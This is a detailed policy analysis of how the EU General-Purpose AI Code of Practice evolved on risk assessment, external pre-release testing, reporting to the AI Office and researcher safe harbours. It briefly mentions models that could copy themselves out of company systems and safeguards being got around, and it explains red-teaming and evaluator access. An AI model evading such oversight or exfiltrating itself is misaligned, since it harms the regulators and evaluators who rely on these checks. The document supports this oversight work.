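- The Digital Markets Act covers designated "gatekeepers", a group that excludes some model providers, and does not require them to assess risks to fundamental rights.

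CDT Europe also pointed out that downstream companies would often lack the information to assess these risks. Under the third draft, a provider had to document how it looked for bias or child abuse images in its training data, but did not have to share this by default with the companies building on its model. It is a poor division of work to make those companies responsible while letting the provider keep the relevant information.

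The condition that a risk be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" is a much bigger obstacle for the rights groups. CDT Europe argued that once a model is powerful enough to fall into the regulated class, its provider should assess all its large-scale risks, whether or not they come from the model's most advanced abilities. It relied on Recital 110, which mentions harmful bias, discrimination and privacy among the risks that international approaches have identified, and links systemic risk to a model's reach as well as its capabilities. It also noted that Article 41 lets the Commission set its own rules when technical standards do not sufficiently address fundamental rights, and thought it would be odd to let a code neglect those rights when a standard may not.

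These are good reasons to read the definition generously, but they don't remove the condition. A recital can help interpret an article but can't delete words from it. CDT's joint letter relies mainly on the later part of the definition, about reach and negative effects, where the text supports the signatories. It also quotes the International AI Safety Report, an expert review of the evidence, which describes abuse images, biased output and privacy violations as already "well established". That proves the harms are real, but it may also weaken the signatories' case, because a harm that older and weaker models already cause is harder to call specific to the most advanced ones.

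CDT Europe answered this problem better by arguing that some rights risks grow with capability. It cited research which found that larger language models processed African-American English better but could show more prejudice against its speakers. If this holds more widely, discrimination can meet the condition. But one line of research on one dialect can't establish this for every right, so the evidence supports assessing particular risks rather than adding fundamental rights as a whole to the mandatory list.

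Whether discrimination qualifies depends on what "specific" means. If it means that only the most advanced models can cause the harm, discrimination does not qualify, but neither does much of the Chairs' own list. Large-scale fraud, which the third draft includes under manipulation, does not require a frontier model. If it means that advanced models make the harm considerably worse, fraud qualifies, and some forms of discrimination probably do too. The Chairs' four risks fit this looser reading better, but it makes ruling out rights risks in advance difficult to justify. The procedure in the final text is easier to defend because it leaves the question open until someone has examined the particular model.

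One of CDT Europe's complaints was simply mistaken. It wrote that the third draft omitted environmental risks altogether, but they appear in Appendix 1.2.

### An example: child sexual abuse material

Suppose a provider is about to release a very capable model that generates text and images, and users could get it to produce sexual images of children. Under the first draft, the provider could have chosen whether to assess this as a systemic risk, because it was not among the six mandatory risks. How to treat it was still undecided.

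The third draft made the duty conditional. Appendix 1.2 named the risk, so the provider could hardly claim that it was unforeseeable. But the provider could argue that the risk was not specific to high-impact capabilities, because much smaller image generators already produce such material. If that argument held, the Code did not require the provider to develop scenarios for the risk, test for it or set a level at which it would stop the release. The provider only had to record its selection of risks in the Model Report.

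Under the final text, the provider has to put the risk on its initial list, because sexual abuse of children is plainly a matter of fundamental rights and, under a recital, signatories should interpret the appendix in good faith where there is doubt. The provider must then analyse the risk, using any incidents involving similar models. Suppose it finds that the new model can turn one ordinary photograph into convincing abuse videos, in greater volume than any earlier model could. It would then be hard to deny that advanced capabilities create the added risk, and the full assessment would become mandatory. If the model adds nothing to what older tools can do, the provider may still decide that the risk is not systemic.

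So the final text requires a provider to list and analyse the risk, but whether a full assessment follows depends on the provider's own decision. However, the provider must always carry out the full assessment for the same model's ability to help with a biological weapon.

This determines whether a signatory has to look for the problem before release, as part of its systemic risk work, or can leave it to ordinary content moderation. It doesn't make the images lawful or exempt the provider from other laws.

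### What companies' own frameworks cover

The Chairs' explainer on the third draft defended the approach partly by arguing that many companies already used similar safety frameworks. The letter's signatories checked the nine frameworks the explainer cited and concluded that only one set out to deal meaningfully with human rights and child sexual abuse material. Google's and Meta's left out bias and discrimination. The signatories' objection was fair, because companies' failure to assess a risk is poor evidence that the law doesn't require them to.

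Later versions of the companies' frameworks were not much broader. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares Measure 2.1 with the frameworks published by that autumn. Anthropic's and OpenAI's dated from the spring, before the final Code, while Google DeepMind's and xAI's came out after it. OpenAI's framework tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, but not manipulation, so it did not cover all four of the Code's risks. Anthropic's set thresholds for CBRN weapons and automated AI research. Google DeepMind's did include manipulation. None of these three had a threshold for discrimination, privacy or child sexual abuse material.

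This does not prove that a signatory has broken its commitments. The final text requires a "high-level description" of processes in the Framework, whereas a provider identifies risks separately for each model and reports on this to the AI Office. A reader of the published Framework therefore could not tell whether a company had worked through the broader types of risk properly or had treated the exercise as a formality and rejected every rights risk at the last step.

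## Outside testing before release

Article 55 of the Act makes providers responsible for testing how far their models pose the risks they have identified, but lets them use their own staff. Civil society groups wanted the Code to require outside testers as well.

Civil society groups wanted testing by people independent of the company to be the default for every model with systemic risk. They wanted it done before release, while a bad result could still delay the launch, and they wanted the testers to have deeper access to the model than an ordinary customer gets. The Chairs handled these points separately, so a draft can be strong on one and weak on another.

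### The case for outsiders

Nine days after the third draft came out, Lisa Soder of Interface, a Berlin think tank, and Amin Oueslati of The Future Society argued for third-party assessment by default in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (2025). They would have exempted only a provider that had searched for four weeks without finding a qualified assessor.

Their main argument is that companies have a conflict of interest, which can influence the many choices involved in testing a model. A tester checking whether a model can help someone grow a pathogen has to decide which tasks to set, how many attempts to allow, whether the model may search the web, how hard to push when it refuses, and what score should cause concern. Each choice may be defensible and still lower the result. A company with a launch date has a reason to prefer the lower result, even if nobody there intends to cheat.

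Soder and Oueslati cite Enron, Wirecard and Boeing as companies where internal checks failed. But Enron and Wirecard also had outside auditors, which they chose and paid. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts, and EY approved Wirecard's. These two scandals therefore support giving outside reviewers independence and access more than they support simply having outside reviewers.

The paper also points to other EU laws. Under the Digital Services Act, very large online platforms undergo an outside audit every year, although the technology is sensitive and the auditors are new to the work. Medical devices and machinery also face third-party checks, and the paper asks why these models shouldn't if "syringes and boilers" do. The platform comparison is closer, because an inspector can check a boiler against an established technical standard, while nobody has yet agreed on a standard for how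 much help with a biological weapon is too much.

They answer the objection that mandatory testing would slow innovation by arguing that Europe is more likely to gain from using large models than from building them. A carmaker can usually make its suppliers certify their parts, but a start-up that builds on a large company's model has to accept whatever terms it gets, so it would benefit from an independent check on the model. The cost would be small for companies that spend millions or billions on training. This is a good argument if the start-up can see the results, but a report that goes only to a regulator won't help it choose between two models.

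Access matters because black-box testing, in which a tester can only type questions and read answers, may lead to the wrong conclusion. If a model refuses to explain how to culture a dangerous virus, it may lack the knowledge, or it may have the knowledge and a safeguard that someone will eventually get around. A tester can find out which by using a version without the safeguards. In *Securing External Deeper-than-Black-Box GPAI Evaluations* (2025), Alejandro Tlaie and Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain argued for going further and letting outside evaluators examine a model's internal workings. They also discussed how to do this remotely while protecting the company's secrets. They were right to take security seriously, since each additional person with deep access is another way a model could leak.

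The groups' legal basis for all of this was Recital 114 of the Act, which refers to adversarial testing, "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". Supporters could point out that the legislators had outside testing in mind, and opponents could reply that "or" appears to let a company choose. A recital can't create a duty by itself, and this one doesn't settle the matter. But it did give the Chairs room to define when outside testing is "appropriate", and they did so in the second draft.

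### How the duty changed

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), by Nuria Oliver, Alexander Peukert, Matthias Samwald and the other Chairs, included a commitment to outside testing with no exceptions. Under Sub-Measure 17.1, signatories "will ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment". The draft gave the AI Office and suitable third parties as examples of who might do the testing.

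The sentence was less settled than it looks, and the Chairs clearly expected to add conditions. The measure above it only required companies to "enable" independent assessment "as appropriate, especially for high severity tiers". The Chairs also asked readers when outside assessment would be counterproductive or unnecessary, and how the Code should allow for the immaturity of the evaluation industry.

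Five weeks later, Measure 16.1 of the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* set the conditions. A provider needed outside assessment of a risk only if it could not give sufficient evidence that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk itself, for instance because the assessment required information sensitive to national security. A provider that then searched in good faith and found nobody qualified could rely on its own assessment and explain this in its Model Report.

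Some respondents had asked for stricter requirements than those in the first draft, while others wanted outside assessment to be entirely voluntary. As a compromise, the Chairs required outside assessment in only two situations. They kept the fallback to internal assessment to meet the providers' objection that the field was too young. They also chose not to require assessors to be resident in the EU, which was sensible because some of the most experienced, including METR, are elsewhere.

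The condition about expertise treats outside testing as a remedy for a lack of skill, but the groups wanted it as a remedy for a conflict of interest. A company with fifty excellent biologists has the same interest in a reassuring result as a company with none. The other condition was more useful, but it compared a model with everything on the market, so once one company had released a riskier model, its competitors could match it and argue that they were adding no risk.

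In the third draft, which Digital Watch reproduces, the Chairs made outside assessment the default again. Measure II.11.1 covered every systemic risk the provider had identified, and in-house expertise no longer mattered. A model was exempt if the provider had safely derived it from another model, or if it was "similarly safe as or safer than" one already on the market. Providers had to make best efforts to find an assessor, for example by starting early and keeping a public call open for at least two weeks. If they found none, they had to treat the missing assessment as a source of additional risk and uncertainty when deciding whether to release the model. A failed search could therefore in principle count against release, whereas under the second draft the company only had to explain it.

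The Chairs also made concessions. The duty would start only on 2 November 2025, to give companies time to find assessors. A company could turn down an assessor who would not agree to protect its confidential information, even if that left it without an assessor. Some stakeholders had worried about the earlier suggestion that the AI Office might do the testing. The Chairs replied that companies could choose their own assessors, as long as these met the criteria.

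This did not satisfy the technology industry, whose trade bodies called the outside assessments "burdensome", according to the law firm Slaughter and May. Some in the industry wanted outside assessment to become optional again, with the Code only encouraging it when the model added risk, the company lacked expertise and a qualified assessor was available. The second draft had required only one of the first two conditions. Requiring both would have meant that a company with expert staff never needed an outside assessor, however dangerous its model.

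The industry did not get this in the final text. Appendix 3.5 requires signatories to have qualified independent external evaluators test the model, in addition to their own evaluations. A signatory is exempt if the model is similarly safe with regard to the risk in question, or if it fails to appoint an evaluator despite searching early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days.

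| Text | When outside testing is required | If the provider finds no evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | Before every release, to a "sufficient" extent | No rule |
| Second draft | When the provider can't show that the model adds no risk, or lacks the expertise or information | It relies on its own assessment and explains why |
| Third draft | Before every release, unless the model is safely derived or similarly safe | It takes the extra risk and uncertainty into account |
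| Final text | For each systemic risk, unless the model is similarly safe in that respect | It takes the extra uncertainty into account |

Twenty business days is four weeks, as Soder and Oueslati had proposed, and twice the third draft's minimum. Their proposal may have had an effect, but the Chairs may simply have reused a figure from elsewhere in the third draft, where they gave 20 business days as an example of enough time for testing. Soder and Oueslati did not get their main request, that a failed search be the only exemption.

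The final duty also covers less than the third draft's, which required outside "systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations". Appendix 3.5 requires only the evaluations, so a provider needs outsiders to measure what its model can do but can judge for itself how likely the harm is and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Much of the disagreement about a dangerous model is likely to be over those judgements.

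Exceptions have made the duty to have outsiders test models before release weaker than in the first draft, but it is stronger than in the second in two ways. A company that wants to skip outside testing must now show that its model is similarly safe under set criteria, whereas the second draft required only "sufficient evidence" that the model added no risk. A failed search for outside testers also now counts as added uncertainty. Previously, the company only had to explain the failure.

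### The exemption for similarly safe models

Some exemption of this kind makes sense because companies release many versions of the same model, including smaller and cheaper ones, and having outsiders test each from scratch would waste the time of a small number of specialists. The important questions are how closely a new model must resemble the old one to qualify, and who decides whether it does.

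The third draft set conditions for both models. The earlier model had to be on the market already and have no known serious safety or security flaws. It also had to have gone through the Code's risk process and met the company's criteria for acceptable risk, unless it had come out before 2 May 2025. The company needed good information about the earlier model's design, capabilities and safeguards. The Chairs assumed that a company had this information about its own models and fully open-source ones, so it could compare its model with somebody else's fully open-source model.

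The new model was not allowed to create any new or different risk scenarios that the provider could reasonably foresee. Its scores on state-of-the-art tests of relevant capabilities and risks had to be "all lower or equal". It could not have additional modalities (such as image processing), capabilities or affordances (such as access to a web browser), and there could be no other reason to think it riskier.

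The Ada Lovelace Institute said the third draft made it harder for providers to exempt themselves from outside assessment, but WITNESS said the draft left wide room for exemption.

The Ada Lovelace Institute was right about the direction of change. In the December draft, a company with strong in-house expertise could avoid outside assessment by giving "sufficient evidence" that its model resembled others, and many respondents complained that it was unclear what counted as sufficient. In the March draft, expertise no longer helped, and a model lost the exemption for similarly safe models if it scored higher on even one relevant test. That made the exemption almost useless to a company releasing its most capable model so far, which is when outside testing matters most.

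WITNESS was right that the provider still made the decision. The provider ran the comparison and chose the benchmarks, and no outsider had to agree before release. It could also end up without an assessor if its search failed or it rejected the candidates over confidentiality. The earlier model need not have had outside testing either, since it might itself have been exempt or have predated the rules. The room for exemption was therefore wide for smaller models and minor updates, but not for a new flagship model.

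The final text moves somewhat towards what WITNESS feared. Appendix 2 keeps the comparison of benchmark scores, but lets a provider disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially increase the risk. This is reasonable for one release, since scores vary slightly by chance and a gain of half a percentage point does not justify a month of outside testing. But a provider can use each exempt model as the reference for the next, so small increases over five releases could add up to a large one that no outsider has examined. A regulator could object that this defeats the purpose of the exemption, and the chapter's instruction to interpret its measures in light of their purpose would support that objection. The third draft left much less room for the problem, because it did not allow the scores to rise at all.

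The final text also makes the exemption fairer by comparing models on each risk separately. The third draft compared whole models, so an improvement in one area could trigger outside assessment of every risk. Under the final text, a model that has improved at hacking but not at biology needs outside testers for hacking risks but may not need them for biological ones, which frees evaluators for more important work.

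### Who can test, and what they can see

The first draft had no criteria for evaluators, and the Chairs asked readers to suggest some. The second draft required evaluators to have expertise in the risk, technical skill in evaluating models where relevant, adequate information security and "sufficient levels of independence from the provider". Independence included policies on conflicts of interest and contract terms to ensure impartial results.

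In the third draft, the Chairs described the required expertise much more exactly. An evaluation team had to include several people who each met at least one of three requirements:

- relevant research or engineering experience, shown for example by a PhD or peer-reviewed publications
- having designed a peer-reviewed or widely used evaluation for the risk
- at least three years of applied work in a directly relevant field

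The same requirements applied to a company's own team. Appendix 3.4 of the final text keeps similar qualifications, as indications of adequate expertise. They are sensible, and they leave room for people who learned the work outside universities.

The independence requirements, by contrast, became weaker. The duty still called for "independent external assessors", but the criteria replaced the passage about contract terms and conflicts of interest with a requirement that assessors agree to protect the company's confidential information. The criteria in Appendix 3.5 likewise cover expertise, security and confidentiality. A company can choose an evaluator that depends on it for most of its income, and whether this breaches the Code depends on what "independent" means. This is a loss, because conflict of interest was the main argument for outside testing.

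The second draft also promised assessors the "ability to independently report results" and protection from retaliation, including restrictions on their access. The third draft dropped both promises from its measure on testing before release, though it still protected researchers who test a model after release from retaliation. The Chairs noted that the Model Report should respect existing agreements with outside assessors, such as restrictions on publication. An evaluator might therefore find a serious problem, tell the company, and have no right under the measure to tell anyone else.

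Access improved, at least on paper. Measure II.4.11 of the third draft listed what evaluators should get where necessary:

- the model without its safeguards
- its reasoning before it answers, known as its chain of thought
- its logits, the raw scores from which it selects each word
- the ability to fine-tune it, meaning to train it further, in order to bring out hidden capabilities
- enough computing power and engineering support to run the tests properly

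In some cases evaluators might also get grey-box access, a partial view of the model's inner workings, or white-box access, a full view that includes its weights (the numbers that training produces). This came close to what Tlaie and Farrell wanted. But the company had to provide only the least access sufficient for rigorous testing, and it decided case by case what that was. The final text likewise provides for access to a model's internal activity and to the version with the fewest safeguards, "as appropriate".

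The third draft also barred companies from storing and analysing an evaluator's questions and the model's answers without express permission. Otherwise, a company might learn which questions to prepare for, making the test less useful the next time. The final text keeps this rule.

The Chairs suggested giving evaluators at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. This figure is an example, so a company that gave them a week would have to explain why, but it would not automatically have broken its promise.

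### A worked example

A provider with a strong team of biologists may have a new model that is somewhat better than its last at planning laboratory experiments and finding out why they failed. The provider's own team has tested the model and thinks the risk is acceptable. Does the provider still need outside testers?

The first draft required a company to ensure sufficient independent testing before every release, even if it had an in-house testing team. It is unclear how much testing would have been sufficient, and a short round by one outside group might have been enough.

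Under the second draft, whether the company needs outside testers probably depends on its competitors' models. The company has the expertise, so the second condition doesn't apply unless the test requires classified information about weapons. If a competitor's model already on the EU market is at least as capable in biology and has comparable safeguards, the company can argue that its own model adds no risk and go without outside testers. If its model is the most capable available, it needs them, but only for the biological risk.

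The third draft gives a much clearer answer. The new model scores higher than the old one on relevant tests, so the two are not similarly safe. The company could look for another model to compare it with, but it would need detailed information about that model, which it is unlikely to have about a competitor's closed one. Unless an open-source model happens to be as good, outside assessors have to examine the new model, and they have to cover all the systemic risks the company has identified, including those unrelated to biology. (A release in September 2025 would have escaped, because the duty had not yet started.)

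Under the final text, the answer depends on what "somewhat" means. If the model gets two more textbook questions right out of a hundred, the company can call this a minor increase that does not materially affect the risk, and skip the outside testing. But if the old model gave vague advice about a failed experiment and the new one reliably finds and corrects the mistake, the increase is hard to call minor, because someone without laboratory experience would need that kind of help. The company then needs outside evaluators for the biological risk, unless it searches properly and can't find any.

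The company's biologists decide which of these descriptions fits. They are probably the best-informed people to do so, but they work for the company that wants to release the model, so they still have a conflict of interest in borderline cases.

### Practice since the Code

The leading developers were using outside testers before the Code required it. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the Act's duties began to apply, and the model's system card describes tests by several outside organisations, including METR. OpenAI was already doing this, so the tests are weak evidence that the Code changed anything. The duty is likely to make more difference at companies that did not already use outside testers, and at any company tempted to stop when a competitor is close behind.

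METR's report on GPT-5 also illustrates the problem with independent reporting. METR had access to the model's reasoning before release, which is more than a black-box test provides. But it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before METR could publish it. METR disclosed this, and the arrangement may have been a reasonable condition for receiving sensitive information. OpenAI would have found it difficult to defend under the second draft, which promised that assessors could report independently, but the final criteria for evaluators do not rule it out.

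The AI Office asked about external evaluation in its first requests for information. It has a new power to evaluate models itself, which it can use to check a company's claim that a new model is similarly safe.

Two companies have since promised more than the Code requires. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed that AI companies embed third-party evaluators, and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever others did. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would match the commitment.

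An evaluator who arrives a month before launch finds a finished model and a company that has already made its plans. The Code leaves this problem open, but evaluators embedded during development could solve it by raising concerns earlier. The Chairs considered something similar in November 2024, when they asked whether outside experts should take part repeatedly, starting before or during training, but the later drafts tied the duty to involve outside evaluators to a model's release.

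Evaluators who work inside a company also find it harder to stay independent, because they may come to share the developers' assumptions. The value of the pledges will depend on who pays the evaluators, what they can see, and whether they can publish findings the company dislikes. The pledges are separate from the Code, so a company could abandon its pledge without breaking its promises as a signatory. Neither pledge covers Google, Mistral AI or xAI, which have also signed the safety chapter.

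## What the AI Office sees before release

An outside evaluator can warn a company about a dangerous model but can't stop its release. Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to restrict or withdraw a model, but it can prevent harm only if it learns of the danger in time. Supporters of early reporting therefore wanted companies to hand over their safety evidence early enough for the office to read it and ask questions before launch.

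Most of this evidence is in two documents. The Framework describes how a company assesses and limits risks across all its models. The Model Report covers a single model, including its test results and the company's reasons for releasing it. Over the four texts, the Chairs tightened the rules on sending the Framework and loosened the deadline for the Model Report.

### The deadline for the Model Report

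Under Sub-Measure 20.3 of the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories "will send" their reports to the AI Office "ahead of the decisions they pertain to", in particular before placing a new model on the market. Signatories also had to write reports at suitable points during development, so the AI Office might have seen one while a model was still in training. But the Chairs set no minimum interval between report and decision, so a signatory could have sent its report the evening before it decided to release the model.

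In Measure 19.4 of the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Chairs made the report due by the time a model was placed on the market and only encouraged companies to send it two weeks earlier. They also limited the reports to models placed on the EU market, whereas the first draft had covered every model with systemic risk that a signatory developed.

The third draft, as Digital Watch reproduces it, kept the release-day deadline but removed the encouragement to report two weeks earlier. The Chairs did not mention the removal in their summary of changes, which reported "no major changes" to this part of the commitment. The encouragement was not binding, but it had given the office its only specific period to read a report before release. The Chairs made one improvement by stating that the office had to receive the Model Report unredacted.

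The final Code of Practice requires a company to create its Model Report before placing the model on the market, but Measure 7.7 only requires the company to give the AI Office access to the report by the time of placement. The report must be unredacted unless national security laws that bind the company require redactions. This exception is not limited to European law, so an American company could also rely on American national security laws.

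Measure 7.7 also lets a company deliver the report up to 15 business days late, "to facilitate the placing on the market of a model". The AI Office must consider the company to be acting in good faith, and the company must send an interim report without delay. The interim report has to contain:

- a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold
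- an account of how the company decided to proceed
- information on whether the model changes the wider risk landscape, for example through a new training technique

The company can leave out the full test results, the description of its safeguards and any reports by outside evaluators. For up to three weeks after launch, the AI Office may therefore have the company's argument without most of the evidence needed to check it.

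The deadline for reporting on upgrades is also loose. A company that deliberately changes a model must finish the new assessment and update the report before releasing the change, but it has five business days after confirming the update to share the report with the AI Office. It can use the 15-day delay for updates too.

The final July text is stricter than the March draft about keeping reports current. In March, the Chairs dropped a fixed six-month cycle for repeating risk assessments, and companies only had to update a report after a material change. The July text requires an updated report at least every six months for a company's most capable models. A company can skip this if the model hasn't changed, if a more capable one is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe for each of its risks.

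### What the report has to contain

Sub-Measure 13.8 of the first draft required a company to send the AI Office the same report it used internally for its decision. The Chairs dropped this rule in December and instead asked for the reasoning and information the company used to justify its decision.

An internal paper might record that a test gave a worrying result, that two researchers wanted another month, and that a competitor was about to launch. A report to the regulator could justify the release honestly without mentioning the disagreement or the competitor. In the third draft, the Chairs narrowed the required reasoning further, to whether the systemic risk was acceptable, because commenters had pointed out that many factors can influence a release.

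The final text partly makes up for this by giving the AI Office more evidence. For every relevant evaluation, the company must include at least five random samples of the testers' inputs and the model's outputs, and must supply more if the office asks. The office can use these samples to check, for instance, whether a model failed a biology task or gave a nearly correct answer that the company scored too harshly. The third draft's list of contents did not include such samples. The company must also supply the model's system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a user's question) and describe how it plans to develop the model over the next six months.

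Smaller companies can give less detail, and one report can cover several models if the assessment of one makes no sense without the others. The required contents became much more exact after November 2024, but the rule that the office must see the internal version disappeared.

### The Framework and a lost early assessment

The first draft gave the AI Office access to the latest version of each company's Framework but set no deadline. The second draft, in December, specified that the Office would receive an unredacted copy within five business days of a confirmed update, and the two later texts kept that deadline.

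The final text requires a company to confirm its Framework no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class, and no later than two weeks before release. The four-week deadline usually comes first, because companies often know long before release that a model will cross the computing threshold. The two-week deadline comes first only if the company notifies the Commission less than six weeks before release. Even then, the AI Office should have the Framework about a week before release.

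This improves on the first draft, but a Framework contains no test results for the new model. It is more useful as an early warning, because for each risk with defined tiers, the company has to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has already reached. If a company expects to reach a new tier for cyberattacks next spring, the office can prepare its questions in the autumn.

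The third draft would have given the office much more information. Measure II.9.2 required the company to send an adequacy assessment specific to the new model within four weeks of notifying the office about it. The assessment had to cover the company's development plans, the risks it had identified, the capabilities it expected, its planned safeguards and any results it already had. Models safely derived from earlier ones were exempt.

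The company also had to consider risks that might arise before release, such as a model that could copy itself out of the company's systems or one that made the company's AI researchers five times as productive. If these risks were significant and the situation had materially changed, the company had to send the office an updated assessment at its development milestones, unless it had completed one in the previous 12 weeks.

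The final text has no counterpart to this assessment in its commitments on the Framework and the Model Report. A company still has to assess its Framework at least once a year, but Measure 1.4 requires it to send the office only the Framework and its updates. Many stakeholders, especially providers, had complained about the paperwork in the second draft's version, and the Chairs said in March that they expected to streamline the assessments further. Dropping the assessment saved companies some work, but it removed the only document from which the AI Office would have learned about a particular model's risks months before launch. That was probably a greater loss to the office than the delay in sending Model Reports, which is at most three weeks.

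### A release under the first draft and the final text

Suppose a company new to the Code notifies the AI Office on 5 October 2026 that it is training a model above the threshold. On 22 February 2027 it decides to release the model, and on 1 March it does so. Ignoring public holidays, the latest dates would be:

| Date | First draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| 2 November 2026 | No deadline for the Framework | The company confirms its Framework |
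| 9 November 2026 | No deadline for the Framework | The AI Office has the unredacted Framework |
| During development | The office gets reports ahead of the decisions they concern | The company owes no Model Report yet |
| 22 February 2027 | The office has the report before the company decides on release | The company may still be writing the report |
| 1 March 2027 | The model is released | The model is released; the office gets the Model Report or an interim one |
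| 22 March 2027 | No further deadline | The office gets the full report if the company used the delay |

In this example, the first draft gives the office about a week with the evidence, but only because the company decided a week before launch. If the company had decided on the morning of 1 March, the office might have had a few hours. Under the third draft, the office would have had the model-specific assessment by 2 November, four months before release, and the Model Report on 1 March.

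### Outside authority over release

The first draft also raised the possibility of outside involvement in release decisions. Sub-Measure 14.3 required a company's Framework to state when its decisions would "have input or require authorisation from external actors", including the AI Office, but it did not give the office a veto.

In December, the Chairs removed authorisation from the duty and changed "when" to "if and when". They added that companies did not have to involve anyone but had to be open about whether they did. They linked this to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which leading AI companies had made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The third draft took the same approach.

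Under the final text, a company must state in its Framework whether outside input influences these decisions and, if so, through what process. In the Model Report, it must then state whether such input informed the decision on that model. A company can therefore comply by writing that no government or other outside body has any influence. The final text is softer than the first draft because it drops the reference to authorisation, but it requires companies to report what happened in each case, which the first draft's measure did not.

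### Would early reports amount to pre-approval?

A company can be required to report before release without having to wait for permission, though providers feared that early reports would become an approval step in practice. Cosmetics makers in the EU, for example, must give notice of a product before selling it, but no authority has to approve the notice. The Code could have set a two-week reading period and stated that the company was free to launch when it ended, regardless of the AI Office's view.

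The providers' fear was still reasonable. If the office raised a serious question three days before launch, a cautious company would probably wait until it was settled, because launching anyway would look bad in a later investigation. The office might also take a long time to reply because it has so few staff. An early report would not have created a formal veto, but it could have delayed some releases, which was part of what supporters wanted.

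The case for early reports is strongest for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. If the AI Office finds a serious problem a week after launch, the company can switch off a closed model but can't recall downloaded copies of an open-weight one. The Chairs recognised this limit in the second and third drafts, where they asked companies to plan how they would take a model off the market only if it was "not openly released". They could have set an earlier deadline just for open-weight models, or for models that reach a new risk tier. That would have answered much of the worry about routine delays. The first draft came closest, with a rule that a report's timing should be proportionate to the severity of the risk.

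The wider complaint about overreach continued after the deadline moved to release day. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, welcomed several improvements but objected to provisions "beyond AI Act requirements". It argued that some of these would use up limited risk-management resources without clear benefit.

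### The requests for information in 2026

The exact deadline mattered less in the first year than it does now, because the AI Office could not yet order a recall. Even if a report had arrived early with an alarming result, the Office would have had to rely on persuasion.

That changed in August 2026, when the AI Office gained its enforcement powers and sent its first formal requests for information, including questions on safety and security practices.

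Under Article 91 of the Act, the AI Office can ask providers for the documents they must keep and for any further information it needs to assess compliance. A company that supplies misleading information risks a fine. Signatories should already have given the office much of the safety information in their Frameworks and Model Reports, so these requests can help it check whether those documents are complete. The requests matter more for companies such as Meta that have not signed the Code and never promised to send a Model Report.

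This power could also partly make up for the Chairs' decision to drop the rule on internal reports. If a Model Report seems too reassuring, the office can ask for the underlying analysis, including documents the company did not write for a regulator. But the office has to know what to ask for and must justify each request.

It is less clear whether the office could use Article 91 to demand evidence about an unreleased model. The office will often know that the model exists, because the company has to notify it. But the company might argue that the evidence is not due until release, and the deadline in Measure 7.7 would support that argument.

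## Access for outside researchers after release

Before release, a company and a few evaluators have some weeks to find a model's faults. Afterwards, academics, journalists and campaign groups can look for whatever the tests missed. For most leading models, they need an account, which the company can close.

### Why researchers need permission

A closed model runs on the company's servers, and users reach it through a website or an API, which lets their software send questions to the model. The terms of service usually forbid attempts to get around the safeguards or obtain dangerous content. Researchers have to attempt both to test whether the safeguards work. In abuse monitoring, it is hard to distinguish a researcher checking whether a model will explain how to make a nerve agent from someone who wants to make one.

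If the company closes a researcher's account, the study ends, and nobody can rerun the tests to confirm the results. Breaking the terms may also expose the researcher to a legal claim. Even if companies rarely sue, a doctoral student without a lawyer may well choose a safer topic. Nobody counts the studies that researchers decide not to start, so it's hard to know how much research is lost this way.

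In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked companies to promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith (a legal safe harbour) and not to suspend their accounts (a technical safe harbour). They thought the companies' own access programmes were a poor substitute, partly because these were not independent of the companies' interests.

Supporters of outside research wanted the Code to provide access, resources, freedom to publish and a safe harbour. These depend on each other. Researchers with permission to test a model can do little if they can't afford thousands of queries, and the public learns nothing from their results if the company suppresses them.

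### From an example to a commitment

Sub-Measure 17.2 of the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* covered three of the four requests, but not the freedom to publish. Under it, signatories "will enable meaningful independent testing" after deployment, but only "as appropriate". This "could include" letting independent researchers study a model by giving them, for example, sufficient access, resources and assurances that the company would not retaliate against legitimate research, but none of these was required. The Chairs also asked readers when safe harbours for research would be appropriate.

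In December, the Chairs wrote that few respondents had objected to this measure, so they used the second draft to explain what a safe harbour might entail. Measure 16.2 of the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* committed signatories to ensuring "sufficient exploratory assessment" by outsiders after release. Providers of closed models had to create a safe harbour regime, including "secure and non-restrictive access" to the deployed model for anyone who followed the rules of engagement. These providers also could not restrict what assessors published, as long as the assessors followed a responsible disclosure framework, which means telling the company about a flaw and giving it time to fix it before publishing.

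The proposed KPIs were much more concrete. Assessors would get access within 30 days of a formal request, barring exceptional circumstances, and could publish after a 60-day notice period. Companies would set up bug bounties (rewards for people who find flaws) and include all independent test results in their Model Reports. Another KPI was a policy protecting assessors from "legal or financial consequences" if they acted in good faith and followed the rules.

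The explicit protection against lawsuits was in a KPI, not in the measure, and the Chairs had called the KPIs preliminary. The KPI did not cover account bans, which are the more likely sanction.

### Industry's objections

The industry paper *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, from the German parliament's lobby register, objected to giving external evaluators "non-restrictive" access, sufficient time, engineering support and computing budgets on request. It argued that this went far beyond the current norm, where companies give selected assessors access under strict guidelines and confidentiality rules. It proposed that the Code recognise other approaches after release, such as external research, responsible disclosure and bug bounties.

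This is consistent with the Chairs' remark that few respondents had objected, because that remark concerned the first draft, which left companies to decide what was appropriate. Companies had little reason to complain until December, when the Chairs specified a safe harbour and a 30-day deadline.

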